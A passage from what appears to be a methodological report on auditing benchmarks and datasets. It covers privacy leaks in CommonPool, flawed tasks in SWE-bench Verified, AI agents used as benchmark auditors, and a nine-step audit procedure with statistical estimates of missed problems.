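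### Personal data in CommonPool

Gadre and colleagues released CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, as part of DataComp. Their download program blurs faces by default, but they warned in the datasheet that its face detector could fail. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues measured how often the detector failed and identified other personal data in the collection.

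In April 2025, the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. Software extracted any text from the images, and Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, searched that text and the captions. The researchers then checked flagged items by hand, because Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

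The researchers counted résumés most carefully. A search for terms such as "curriculum vitae" returned 3,634 images that they could download. Of these, 805 showed a legible résumé or cover letter that wasn't obviously fake. For 168 of the 805, the researchers found an online profile or news report that matched at least three details. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 such images in the whole dataset, with a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000.

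Hong and colleagues therefore report "at least 136,000". The first version of their paper gave a minimum of 142,000, which they apparently lowered to allow for making several estimates at once. Both figures leave out people without a findable online profile. The 805 documents suggest a total nearer 800,000, although some of those may be fakes that look real.

Some of the 168 résumés gave a person's religion, disability or criminal record, or the birth dates of their children. The university's ethics review board decided the study was not human-subjects research, even though it involved matching strangers' résumés to their online profiles.

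To test the blurring, the researchers ran a different face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none. A manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of these, and the rest were drawings or mistakes. That is under 1% of the sample, but across the whole dataset it would mean between 100 and 119 million images with missed faces (the paper's first version put the minimum at 102 million). The true number is higher, because Rekognition misses faces too.

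Most of the missed faces were smaller than about 20 by 20 pixels, so they would often be hard to recognise on their own. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name. In a separate search, the researchers found 139 images of people whose full name appeared with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and the detector had marked no face in 20 of these. Blurring is optional, and the dataset includes the position of every face the detector found, which would help anyone trying to collect the faces.

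Photo files can contain hidden tags that record where the photo was taken. A program can easily find and delete these tags, but a reviewer who only looks at the images will miss them all. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The researchers examined 5,000 of these more closely and found that 28.6% gave precise coordinates, which suggests the full dataset has about 29 million images with precise coordinates.

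Hong and colleagues argue that no automated cleaning can remove all personal data from a dataset like this. Detection tools can find personal data in familiar forms, but whether information identifies someone depends on context. Blurring a face does little good if the caption names the person. Deleting everything Presidio flags would remove a lot of harmless material and still leave the personal details it missed.

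One audit can't prove that cleaning will always fail, and Gadre and colleagues did not use the best detector available. In their comparison, the one they used found 90.5% of faces and Rekognition found 93.8%. But if those rates held for the whole dataset, switching to Rekognition would have reduced the number of unblurred faces by only about a third, leaving tens of millions of images with unblurred faces.

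### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

The scans described so far examine the data, but in newer benchmarks the fault is often a mismatch between the task and the program that grades it. In each SWE-bench Verified task, a model must fix a problem in real software, and hidden tests check the fix. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three judging each task independently, and kept 500.

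OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

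The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, 16% of the benchmark was faulty after three experts had reviewed every task. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which tasks models kept failing.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks during training. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail. Nobody can detect this by reading the benchmark, because the evidence is in the models. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

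### AI agents as auditors

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, tried to find such mismatches automatically. Their tool, BenchGuard, gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and software environment, and asks it to look for contradictions. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instructions name a heart recording with 1,000 measurements a second, but the reference solution loads one with 100. Neither the instructions nor the solution looks wrong by itself. The benchmark's creators confirmed this fault and 11 others, although they and nine subject experts had already reviewed the tasks in several rounds.

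A fairer test used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark, in which experts had independently corrected 24 faults. The best single model exactly identified 13 of these (54%), and five models together identified 20 (83%). Running all five cost less than $15, but someone then had to sort through the 383 findings they produced, including duplicates.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 168 benchmarks. Their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses two AI agents. One downloads the benchmark and lists where to find each task's instructions, reference answer and grading code. The other opens those files and reports faults in the instructions, the software environment or the grading. It cites evidence for each fault, rates its severity and suggests a fix.

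The auditor agent rates a task by estimating whether most of five competent developers would pass the tests if given only the instructions. A fault is minor if a specialist could work around it with some effort, and major if essential information is missing or the tests check for the wrong thing. Auditing cost about $0.60 per task.

The team audited 34,285 tasks, sampling from the larger benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

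| Type of benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images with text | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

The safety figure depends heavily on a few benchmarks. Seven of the 22 account for about three quarters of the tasks with major faults, and the agent flagged at least 96% of tasks in three benchmarks. One fault in a shared grading program can affect every task, but the agent could also have made the same mistake every time. In the median safety benchmark, about 27% of tasks had a major fault. Safety benchmarks often use another model as the judge, and grading caused about half of their problems.

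### How accurate is Auto Benchmark Audit?

Wang and colleagues compared its findings with three lists of known faults. These figures count only exact matches.

| Benchmark | Known faults | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 21 that its maintainers fixed | 67% | 58% |
| BIXBench | 24 that experts corrected | 63% | 50% |
| ScienceAgentBench | 12 that BenchGuard found and the creators confirmed | 83% | 41% |

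The 83% figure is the least informative because another AI tool had found those 12 faults, so the list may leave out faults that only people notice. People working independently of the tool being tested made the other two lists, and it missed about a third of the faults on them.

Precision is probably better than the table suggests, because a real fault that isn't on the list counts as a false alarm. When the team checked 56 major findings by hand, they judged 73% fully correct and 18% partly correct. If the 73% held for all major findings, about 19% of all tasks would have a real major fault, not counting any the agent missed. However, the 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them in the safety or medical groups, where the agent reported the most faults.

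The results for SWE-bench Verified suggest that the agent can miss many faults. When it read only the task files, it reported major faults in 21 of the 500 tasks, whereas OpenAI's engineers found them in 82 of 138. The agent therefore caught at most about a quarter of those 82. Including minor faults, it flagged 57 tasks. The two teams defined faults differently, so the comparison is rough, and newer models may do better.

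The agent found more faults when it could also read records of models attempting the tasks. On benchmarks that the team audited both ways, the agent used the files alone to find, on average, about half of the major faults it found with the records. Of 25 major findings the agent made this way on SWE-bench Verified, the team judged 92% fully correct.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, mainly because models seemed to have memorised less of it. Using only the files, the agent reported major faults in 85 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks (12%), compared with 4% in the benchmark OpenAI had retired.

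### What experts leave unsaid

Wang and colleagues argue that experts are the least likely to state their assumptions because they take the context for granted. Tu and colleagues give an example from BIXBench, in which the reference solution removes two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models detected this, but the experts who reviewed the task did not mark it as a fault. Tu and colleagues think the solution's author probably had a sound scientific reason for removing them, but a model that followed the instructions would still get a different answer.

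This explanation is plausible, but neither study compared tasks written by experts with tasks written by other people, and haste could leave the same gaps. Experts also notice many unstated assumptions. They corrected 24 faults in the same set of tasks, and none of the five models identified the exact problem in four of them. One of the four was an ambiguous "frequency ratio", which all five models missed completely.

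### What the rubric does not test

The auditor agent's rubric defines a fault as a gap between what a task specifies and what its tests require, and it has no questions about consent, privacy, licences or offensive content. In Face-Human-Bench, a test of how well models understand images of people, the agent read 200 tasks and reported no major faults and five minor ones. This result concerns the questions and answers, and would be the same whether or not the people in the images had agreed to appear.

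An agent given a different rubric, written for ethical problems, might notice that some images show faces, contrary to the datasheet, or that two sources have incompatible licences. It still couldn't tell from the files whether a person in a photograph had given permission.

### Which mistakes people and tools share

Tools can share blind spots, as human reviewers do. Together, the five models in the BIXBench test found 83% of the 24 faults. They would have found about 95% if they had missed faults independently. With so few faults, the gap may be partly chance, but the models probably also learned from similar text.

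People and programs are least likely to make the same mistake when the work is tedious. A program can read location tags and compare file names as thoroughly in the last file as in the first. A person is more likely to realise that a nickname identifies a local teacher, or that a harmless-looking phrase is a threat. Using both should help with both kinds of problem.

Automated scans and human reviewers are more likely to make the same mistakes when an item is hard to see, like a tiny face in a dark photograph. Their mistakes also overlap when the tool has learned from people. If the people who labelled a classifier's training examples didn't recognise a slur, the classifier probably won't detect it, and a reviewer with a similar background may miss it too. Both will miss a problem when the evidence isn't in the dataset, as with consent. A person who reads only the items a tool has flagged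 will also miss everything the tool missed.

### Bias in the classifiers

Automated tools can also miss some people more often than others. Hong and colleagues compared 400 images whose faces the CommonPool detector had found with 400 whose faces it had missed. The missed faces were on average smaller, darker and younger. "Darker" describes the brightness of the image, which depends on lighting as well as skin colour, and the ages are Rekognition's estimates, which may also be biased. The researchers also looked for children by eye, and 48 of the 854 images with missed faces clearly showed a child under 13. That suggests about 6 million such images in the full dataset.

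An overall recall figure can hide differences between groups. Suppose a detector finds 95% of 9,000 adult faces and 60% of 1,000 children's faces. Its overall recall is 91.5%, even though it misses two in five children's faces. Only separate figures for each group would reveal the problem. Language can also limit what an audit finds. Hong and colleagues analysed only English text, so their audit provides less evidence about the risks to people whose details appear in other languages.

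False alarms can be biased too. If a toxicity classifier has learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse, it will flag posts in which gay people describe their own lives. A team that deletes everything the classifier flags would remove those people's posts from the benchmark and keep any abuse that doesn't contain the word.

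## How is an audit of benchmark data carried out?

An audit combines automated scans with human reading. The quick steps come first because they can save work later. For instance, a team should drop a source that it has no right to use before anyone spends a week reading it.

The nine steps below use a hypothetical benchmark as an example. It has 10,000 questions about renting a home, each with a reference answer. Its creators took 6,000 questions from a public tenants' forum and 3,000 from an older dataset, and wrote the other 1,000 themselves.

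### Step 1: State the use and the possible harms

The auditors first write down what the benchmark is for and whom it could hurt. The rental benchmark tests whether a chatbot gives tenants correct advice, and it could cause three kinds of harm. A landlord might recognise a tenant from a forum post. Some posts insult groups of people. A wrong reference answer could make a bad chatbot look good, which would hurt tenants who rely on that chatbot. Checking the reference answers requires a housing lawyer and a separate sample, so the numbers in this example cover only the first two harms.

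Benchmark creators often leave the purpose vague. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. A benchmark's use can also change. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A mistake in a benchmark's answers matters more in that decision than in a research paper.

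Auditors can start from a standard list of harms or ask the people who might suffer them. A list is quick to use and makes audits easier to compare, but it contains only what its creators thought of. *Representation in AI Evaluations* (Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Portuguese word "bicha", which means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. An auditor from Lisbon might not think to look for it. For the rental benchmark, an hour with a tenants' adviser would probably add a few harms to the list. If reviewers later keep marking items as "other", the list is missing some harms.

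### Step 2: Trace provenance, consent and licence

For every source, the auditors find out who made it, what its terms allow and whether the people in it agreed. Reusing data makes this harder, and 42.6% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed took some of their data from earlier ones. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, interviewed 18 dataset creators, including one who had worked on TweetEval, a benchmark made from several older datasets. Someone else had uploaded it to Hugging Face without crediting the original creators, so a person who found it there couldn't have traced the data from that page.

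Auditors can accept a source's documentation or trace the data back to the people who produced it. Accepting the documentation is reasonable for a set of arithmetic problems with a clear licence, but tracing the data is worth the time for personal posts. Warning signs include a licence from someone who didn't make the data, a contact address that no longer works, and item counts that don't add up.

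In the example, the older dataset's licence allows only research use, so the benchmark must carry the same restriction. The forum's terms allow copying, but nobody asked the writers for consent. The team keeps the posts and records the missing consent as an unsolved problem, which reading the posts more carefully in later steps won't fix.

### Step 3: Scan every item

The team scans all 10,000 items for personal details and abusive language. The scans flag 400 items. Two people read these and confirm 120 as real problems, so the scans' precision is 30%.

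If a looser setting flags 600 more items and people confirm 3 of them, that is one problem per 200 readings. This is only slightly better than the one per 300 that reviewers find in step 5 by reading unflagged items at random. The team might as well stop loosening the setting and spend the time on the random sample, which also shows how much the scans missed.

A broken scan can report no problems, just as a working scan of a clean dataset would. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe a similar failure in their own work in *Auditing the Audit*. They were testing whether small changes to the questions in five safety benchmarks would change two models' scores. For two of the benchmarks, one type of change never reached the program that scored the models, so the models got the original questions every time. A reader would have concluded that the scores were stable. While repairing the software, they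 introduced another error, which they noticed only by inspecting the raw values. Before accepting that a scan found nothing, auditors can test it on a few items with a known problem.

### Step 4: Sample the unflagged items

The team now draws 600 of the 9,600 unflagged items at random, taking one in 16 from each source.

| Source | Items | Flagged | Unflagged | In the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
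| Tenants' forum | 6,000 | 320 | 5,680 | 355 |
| Older dataset | 3,000 | 72 | 2,928 | 183 |
| Written by the team | 1,000 | 8 | 992 | 62 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 | 600 |

Sampling every source at the same rate keeps the arithmetic simple but reveals less about small sources. If reviewers catch 80% of problems and find none in a source, up to about 60 bad items could remain there, whatever its size. That is 2% of the unflagged items from the older dataset but 6% of those the team wrote. Bergman and colleagues raise a similar objection to plain random samples. A random sample of Portuguese posts would be mostly Brazilian and might include too few from Angola or Mozambique to show anything about them. A team worried about a small source can sample it at a higher rate and weight the results accordingly.

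The sample size should depend on how many bad items the team could tolerate. Lawyers face a similar problem in large lawsuits, where software helps to find the relevant documents and most of the rest go unread. They call the share of relevant documents among the unread ones "elusion", according to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021). *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in this field on samples of 2,399 documents, because that number gives a margin of error of two percentage points. A fixed sample size doesn't account for how much harm a missed item would do. If the rental team wanted a clean sample to show that at most 30 bad items remained, it would have to read about 1,200 items at 80% recall.

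### Step 5: Have two people read the sample, with planted items

Two reviewers read the 600 items separately and answer the same written questions about each, such as "Could a landlord recognise the writer?" A short trial helps to find questions that people interpret differently. Before assessing 24 benchmarks for *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) had three people score a single benchmark and then clarified their criteria.

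To measure recall, a colleague who isn't reviewing adds 50 items with known problems. Scientific journals have tried this with peer reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to *BMJ* reviewers. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors, a recall of about 30%. In a 1998 study cited in *The Peer Review Process*, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. The errors in both studies were scientific, so recall for ethical problems could be higher or lower, which is a good reason to measure it.

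The colleague should write new items to plant, run them through the scans and keep only those that pass. The 120 problems from step 3 are unsuitable because scans can find problems of that kind, and the reviewers are looking for what the scans missed. Names and addresses in the planted items should be fictional. The items must also resemble the real ones in length and style, because reviewers who learn to recognise them will appear better at finding problems than they are.

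In the example, one reviewer catches 34 of the 50 and the other 31. They have 25 in common, so together they catch 40, or 80%. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 44.

| Planted problem | Planted | Caught by at least one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A name, address or number in an unusual form | 20 | 19 |
| An insult that contains no obvious slur | 15 | 13 |
| Harmless details that together identify the writer | 15 | 8 |

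Planted items also mean that reviewers see problems more often, which may keep them more alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines this idea for visual search. About 8% of the 650 items in this audit are bad, compared with well under 1% without the planted ones. The measured recall might therefore be too optimistic for a later reading without planted items. Planting also does not replace the second reviewer. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two readers.

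Among the 600 real items, the reviewers find 2 problems. The estimate for all the unflagged items is

2 / (0.8 × 600) × 9,600 = 40.

The estimate rests on only two findings, so its 95% range is wide, from about 5 to 144. That range doesn't include the uncertainty about recall. Catching 40 of 50 is compatible with a true recall of about 66% to 90%, and combining the extremes of both widens the range to between 4 and 174. The estimate also depends on the type of problem. If every hidden problem were a combination of identifying details, where recall was only 8 in 15, the estimate would be 60.

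The same result implies that the scans found 120 of about 160 problems, or 75%, though the range for the unflagged items means the share could be as low as 45% or as high as 96%. Reviewers may also have missed some problems among the 280 flagged items they dismissed in step 3. If they again caught 80% of the real problems, they dismissed about 30. They probably caught more, because the scan had pointed them to the suspicious words. The team could check this by planting known problems among the flagged items.

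### Step 6: Settle disagreements and record the rest

Between them, the two reviewers flag nine of the 600 real items. After discussion, they agree that two are problems and six are harmless. They still disagree about the ninth, a post that names a letting agent and accuses him of lying. One reviewer thinks it exposes a private person, and the other thinks tenants should be able to criticise someone's work. Counting this post as a problem would raise the estimate from 40 to 60, so the team reports both figures.

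Disagreement is normal even among trained reviewers. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed benchmarks using a fixed set of questions. On the 46 papers that two experts read, average agreement was 0.52 on a version of kappa.

When reviewers disagree, the team could require consensus, ask a third person to decide or leave some cases open. Consensus gives one clear answer but can hide that one reviewer gave way to the other. In the BetterBench assessment, at least two people scored each benchmark and then had to agree, and a third was available to break ties but was never needed. This may be because the criteria were clear or because the reviewers compromised easily. A team can tell which if it keeps the scores from before the discussion. If an audit reports no disagreements, the team probably didn't record them.

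### Step 7: Remove, repair or restrict, then recompute the scores

The team has 122 confirmed problems to deal with. It can repair an item by replacing a name or an address, which preserves the question, but anyone who finds the original post through a web search can recover the details. Removing the item is safer but may leave gaps in the test, for example if most questions about eviction contain personal details. Restricting access makes sense when the test needs the sensitive content. In the example, the team repairs 70 items and removes 52.

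Both problems from the random sample involve a rare job and a small village, which together identify the writer. The team should search the 9,000 unread items for similar combinations. If it finds many, it needs a new random sample, because the estimate of 40 applies to the benchmark as it was before the search.

Removing 52 items barely affects the scores. Leaving aside any effect of the repairs, a model that answered 8,000 of the original questions correctly would now score between 79.9% and 80.4%. Other audits have had much larger effects. When Wang and colleagues excluded the tasks that Auto Benchmark Audit had flagged, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Scores would also rise with an auditor that flagged every task that models fail. Wang and colleagues report testing whether this explains the faults that their tool found only by reading records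 of models' attempts.

Corrections can also lower scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, where an AI agent handles requests from airline customers. Some requests are impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. If scores change a lot after a correction, the team should check whether the correction introduced an error, as happened to Li and colleagues.

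### Step 8: Publish the findings and their limits

The rental team could publish this summary:

> We scanned all 10,000 items. The scans flagged 400, and we confirmed problems in 120 of those. Two people then separately read a random 600 of the other 9,600 items and found 2 more with problems. We repaired or removed all 122. The readers caught 40 of 50 planted problems, but only 8 of 15 in which several details together identified the writer. We estimate that about 38 harmful items remain, with a 95% range of roughly 3 to 142 that doesn't include uncertainty about the share of problems the readers catch. The readers disagreed about one other item, and counting it as harmful would raise the estimate to about 58. Nobody asked the forum's writers for consent.

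Many papers would write "Experts found no ethical concerns" instead. Readers would then have no reason to expect 38 harmful items. The same sentence could also describe a much weaker review. The original benchmark contained about 160 bad items. If the team had skipped the scans and asked experts with 80% recall to read 50 random items from it, the experts would have had a 53% chance of finding nothing.

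One dataset creator told Orr and Crawford that if a paper lists a dataset's flaws, "the reviewers would just look at limitations and copy-paste into a review". Conferences can reduce this problem by asking every team for the same numbers, so that reviewers don't compare one team's careful audit with another's vague sentence. *InclusionMed* (2026) screens medical benchmarks against six criteria and shows how many remained after each one, a simple format that would suit an audit.

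The report should also list mistakes in the audit itself. Li and colleagues published their mistakes and concluded that none of their ten model-benchmark combinations qualified as confirmed evidence, partly because they hadn't yet implemented two of their six checks.

### Step 9: Decide what triggers a new audit

A yearly audit catches slow changes that nobody reports, but it may come months after a serious complaint. It's better to combine a date with a list of events, and to agree on the list before release, when nobody has a particular complaint to defend against. For the rental benchmark, the events might be:

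- a new source or a new version
- a confirmed complaint about a kind of harm that the audit didn't look for
- the withdrawal of the older dataset
- a plan to use the scores for regulation or sales
- a better scan for personal details
- strange results, such as strong models failing easy questions.

The last event comes from a check that Zhu and colleagues recommend making during trial runs. If AI agents consistently fail an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, they may be using a shortcut.

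Some events don't require a full audit. If the team adds 500 questions, it can audit those alone. If a forum writer asks for a post's removal, the team can just remove it, but several such requests would be a reason to draw a new sample. The triggers have failed if the benchmark has changed since its last audit and nobody has decided whether the change matters.

### How this compares with published advice

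Orr and Crawford drew seven recommendations from their interviews, which took place in 2022. Most of them correspond to part of an audit.

| Recommendation | Where it fits |
|---|---|
| Diversify the dataset and audit it thoroughly | Steps 3 to 5 |
| Strive for higher quality, including by looking at items by hand | Steps 5 and 7 |
| Start early and iterate | While building the dataset |
| Document openly and communicate limitations | Steps 8 and 9 |
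| Design for particular users and limit inappropriate uses | Steps 1 and 7 |
| Contend with privacy and consent | Step 2 |
| Make the datasets you need | Before building the dataset |

The creators of WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, found black bars across some pictures only by looking at them. One of the creators had earlier worked on images of destroyed villages and refugee camps in Darfur. His team on that project never released the dataset, because a military or terrorist group might have used it to find targets. An audit should keep open the option of not publishing, which is easier to choose before the paper is written.

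But the recommendations don't specify how many items to read, who should read them or how to measure what the readers miss. One interviewee, who had worked on LAION-5B, recommended a dedicated team to produce "sober and detailed statistics" about a dataset's contents. The advice is sensible, but such statistics would have revealed the abuse images that Thiel found in LAION-5B the following year only if they had included a comparison with lists of known images.

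Benchmark checklists are more specific, but most of their questions are about whether the scores are sound. BetterBench has 46 criteria, which Reuel and colleagues derived from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 people. One criterion is whether the creators considered warnings about harmful content, and another covers the licence. None covers consent, personal data or the recall of reviewers. All criteria count equally, so comments in the code matter as much as content warnings. Reuel and colleagues describe the checklist as a minimum standard, but benchmarks still differ in how well they meet it. MMLU, a very widely used test of knowledge, scored 5.5 out of 15, the lowest of the 24 benchmarks assessed, while GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, scored 11.

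Two checklists from 2025 cover validity in more detail. The one by Zhu and colleagues is for checking whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether passing the grader means the task was done, and whether the benchmark's flaws are reported openly. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found problems with the tasks in seven, problems with the grading in seven, and limitations in the reporting of all ten. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including choosing items by random or stratified sampling and explaining any changes to reused data. This advice is useful for steps 1, 2 and 7, but developers could follow all of it and still include private information, such as a stranger's home address, in a benchmark.

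### Which steps have evidence behind them?

Researchers have tested step 3 most directly, although the tests of AI agents covered broken tasks and wrong answers, not ethical problems. The calculations in steps 4 and 5 follow from probability theory, but choosing the groups to sample requires judgement. The evidence for planted items and second readers comes from medicine, visual search and journals. Several teams have shown that the corrections in step 7 change scores.

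Steps 1, 2, 6 and 9 are based mainly on judgement and on cases where someone skipped them. LAION-5B and DukeMTMC are strong reasons to trace sources and plan for withdrawal, but they can't show how much harm a routine check would prevent.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing a whole checklist. They applied theirs to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and corrected the faults they found. This reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. However, they tested the checklist on only one benchmark and applied it themselves. A similar trial for ethical problems would be fairly easy to run. Several teams could audit identical copies of a benchmark containing planted harms and compare what they found.

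### A version for a small team

Two researchers with a few days can still do a useful audit. They can write the list of uses and harms on one page and record the sources, terms and consent in a short table. Basic scans for telephone numbers and email addresses cost almost nothing. An AI audit of the questions and answers, like the one by Tu and colleagues, is also affordable.

If the benchmark has fewer than about 1,000 items, both people should read all of it, which takes each of them up to about 17 hours at a minute per item. For a benchmark as large as the rental one, they could each read 300 random unflagged items mixed with 20 planted ones, which takes a little over five hours. If they catch 16 of the planted items and find no real problems, up to about 1.25% of the unflagged items, or 120 of 9,600, could still be bad. If about 40 were bad, they would have a 37% chance of finding none.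 Twenty planted items also give only a rough measure of recall, since catching 16 is compatible with a true recall between 56% and 94%.

When time is short, the team can drop the sampling by source and read fewer items. It should keep the random selection and the planted items, which add little work and are needed to calculate a limit. Someone outside the team has to write the planted items, which should take an afternoon at most. The planted items matter more if only one person can read the sample. In the rental example, the better of the two reviewers caught 68% of them alone, so a team with only that reviewer should use 68% in its estimate.

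## Who should audit, and what are experts still needed for?

A dataset's makers can do most of an audit themselves, because they know better than anyone else where the items came from and what they threw away. But they want to publish, and they have already decided that the data were acceptable.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Knowledge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The makers | Everything, including discarded items | None | Best on how they built the dataset, but with their own blind spots | Their own time |
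| Colleagues at the same institution | Whatever the makers share | Weak, because they have the same employer | Depends on who is available | Low |
| Ethics review board | Usually the research plan | Moderate | Good on consent, often weak on AI | Sometimes a fee, and a wait |
| Conference | The paper and perhaps some data | Fairly strong, because authors don't pick the reviewers | Varied | Volunteers' time |
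| Outside auditor | Public data, or what a contract allows | Strong if the makers neither choose nor pay the auditor | Can include specialists | Highest |
| People from the groups in the data | Whatever the makers show them | Strong, though they have a stake in the result | Best on how the data could hurt them | Fair pay, and time to explain the project |

The people with the best access to a dataset usually have a reason to be lenient, while more independent reviewers see less of it or have less time. In 2024, for example, NeurIPS gave ethics reviewers in each track 12 days to review up to five papers.

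The dataset's makers can trace the sources and run the scans. Someone outside the team should draw the random sample, write the planted items and word the conclusion, because the team could hide a problem in those steps, even unintentionally. This might take the outsider a few days, much less time than a full audit.

### Could ethics review boards do it?

A review board seems a natural choice of auditor because it can already stop a project. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) examined how well such boards handle AI and data science research. The institute, a British research organisation, reviewed the literature, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts.

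One paper found that ethics committees normally review a project only once, and that their narrow remit lets controversial research through. One project used face recognition to infer people's sexual orientation, and another used it to recognise members of China's Uighur minority. Both passed ethics review because using scraped photographs didn't count as research on human subjects.

Most committee members are unpaid, and many committees lack people who understand AI methods or the field where researchers apply them. Even with shared guidelines, members disagree about whether using social media data requires consent. The institute also cites a 2011 survey of earlier research, which found that some boards approved projects that others restricted or rejected.

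The workshops can show what people in the field worry about, but not how common each problem is. The evidence on companies is especially limited, because they publish little about their committees. None of the company committees that the institute spoke with had a lay member or an outside expert.

The institute made eight recommendations:

- ask researchers for a statement of their work's wider effects on society
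- review risky projects at several stages
- appoint members from more disciplines and from affected groups
- share training, past cases and lists of datasets to avoid
- make company reviews more open
- agree on common principles for AI research
- reward responsible research
- pay for the reviewing.

Review at several stages would help most with benchmarks, because a board that looked again before publication could examine the actual items. But the institute warns that this could take several times as much of members' time as they give now. Workshop participants also disagreed about whether a board should be able to reject a project because of its effects on society.

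Since then, boards have received more guidance. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) gives them a decision tree for determining which regulations apply, and advice for each stage of an AI system's development. The University of Washington has written AI guidance for its own board. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) includes questions for researchers about risks such as bias, but the university says the form "does not change any expectations related to review". All three documents cover research with human participants, so researchers can still build a benchmark from scraped data without board review.

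There is less evidence that boards have become better at applying such guidance. For *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026), Haule, Mloka and Aboud interviewed 25 members and staff of ten health research committees in Tanzania in 2023 and 2024. Only one of the 15 committee members they interviewed was an information technologist. The head of one committee's office said that staff could check whether forms were complete but could not assess an algorithm's fairness. Another called it "nearly impossible" to monitor AI studies after approval. Boards in richer countries may be better equipped, but Pennekamp and colleagues cite a study based on 16 interviews in which researchers learned ethics from mentors and peers because boards lacked the technical background.

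### HABIT's internal review

Some teams replace a review board with their own process. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *HABIT*, released 164 hours of video of roughly ten people working alongside a robot, all full-time employees of the team's institution. Three people reviewed the project before filming began: a senior leader from outside the data-collection team, a data-security reviewer, and the principal investigator, who had submitted it. Song and colleagues describe this review as equivalent to a review board's approval under their institution's requirements, and they say the NeurIPS code permits such an equivalent.

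The precautions were better than those for most datasets described so far. The team explained in a form participants signed that anyone could redistribute the videos and that it couldn't recall other people's downloads. If participants withdraw after the release, the team will remove their videos from the copies it controls within 14 business days. The team also blurred every face, although participants had agreed to appear unblurred. When it retrained a robot model on the blurred videos, the model's score on each of six tasks changed by no more than one success in 20 attempts, so the extra privacy barely affected performance. Other teams could run the same kind of test before deciding that they need identifiable faces.

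The review was much less independent than a board's review normally is. One of the three reviewers was judging their own project, and Song and colleagues mention no reviewer from outside the institution. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, American boards must have at least five members, including one with no connection to the institution.

This matters most for the risk of coercion, because the participants' employer was asking to film them. They had a written guarantee that refusing wouldn't affect their jobs, and they could take complaints to the senior leader. But an employee may hesitate to complain to someone that senior. Replacing the principal investigator with an outside reviewer, who could also receive complaints, would have fixed much of this problem with little effort.

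### Who chooses and pays the reviewers?

Authors who bring in an expert usually choose that person, decide what the expert sees and pay any fee. This can affect the result even when the expert is honest. An expert who hopes for more work may let a borderline item pass, and authors may prefer someone known to be relaxed about privacy.

Authors can also choose which finished reviews to report. If a flawed benchmark has a 30% chance of passing any one review, three independent reviews give it a 66% chance of at least one favourable result (1 − 0.7³). A paper that mentions only that review would mislead readers, even though what it says is true.

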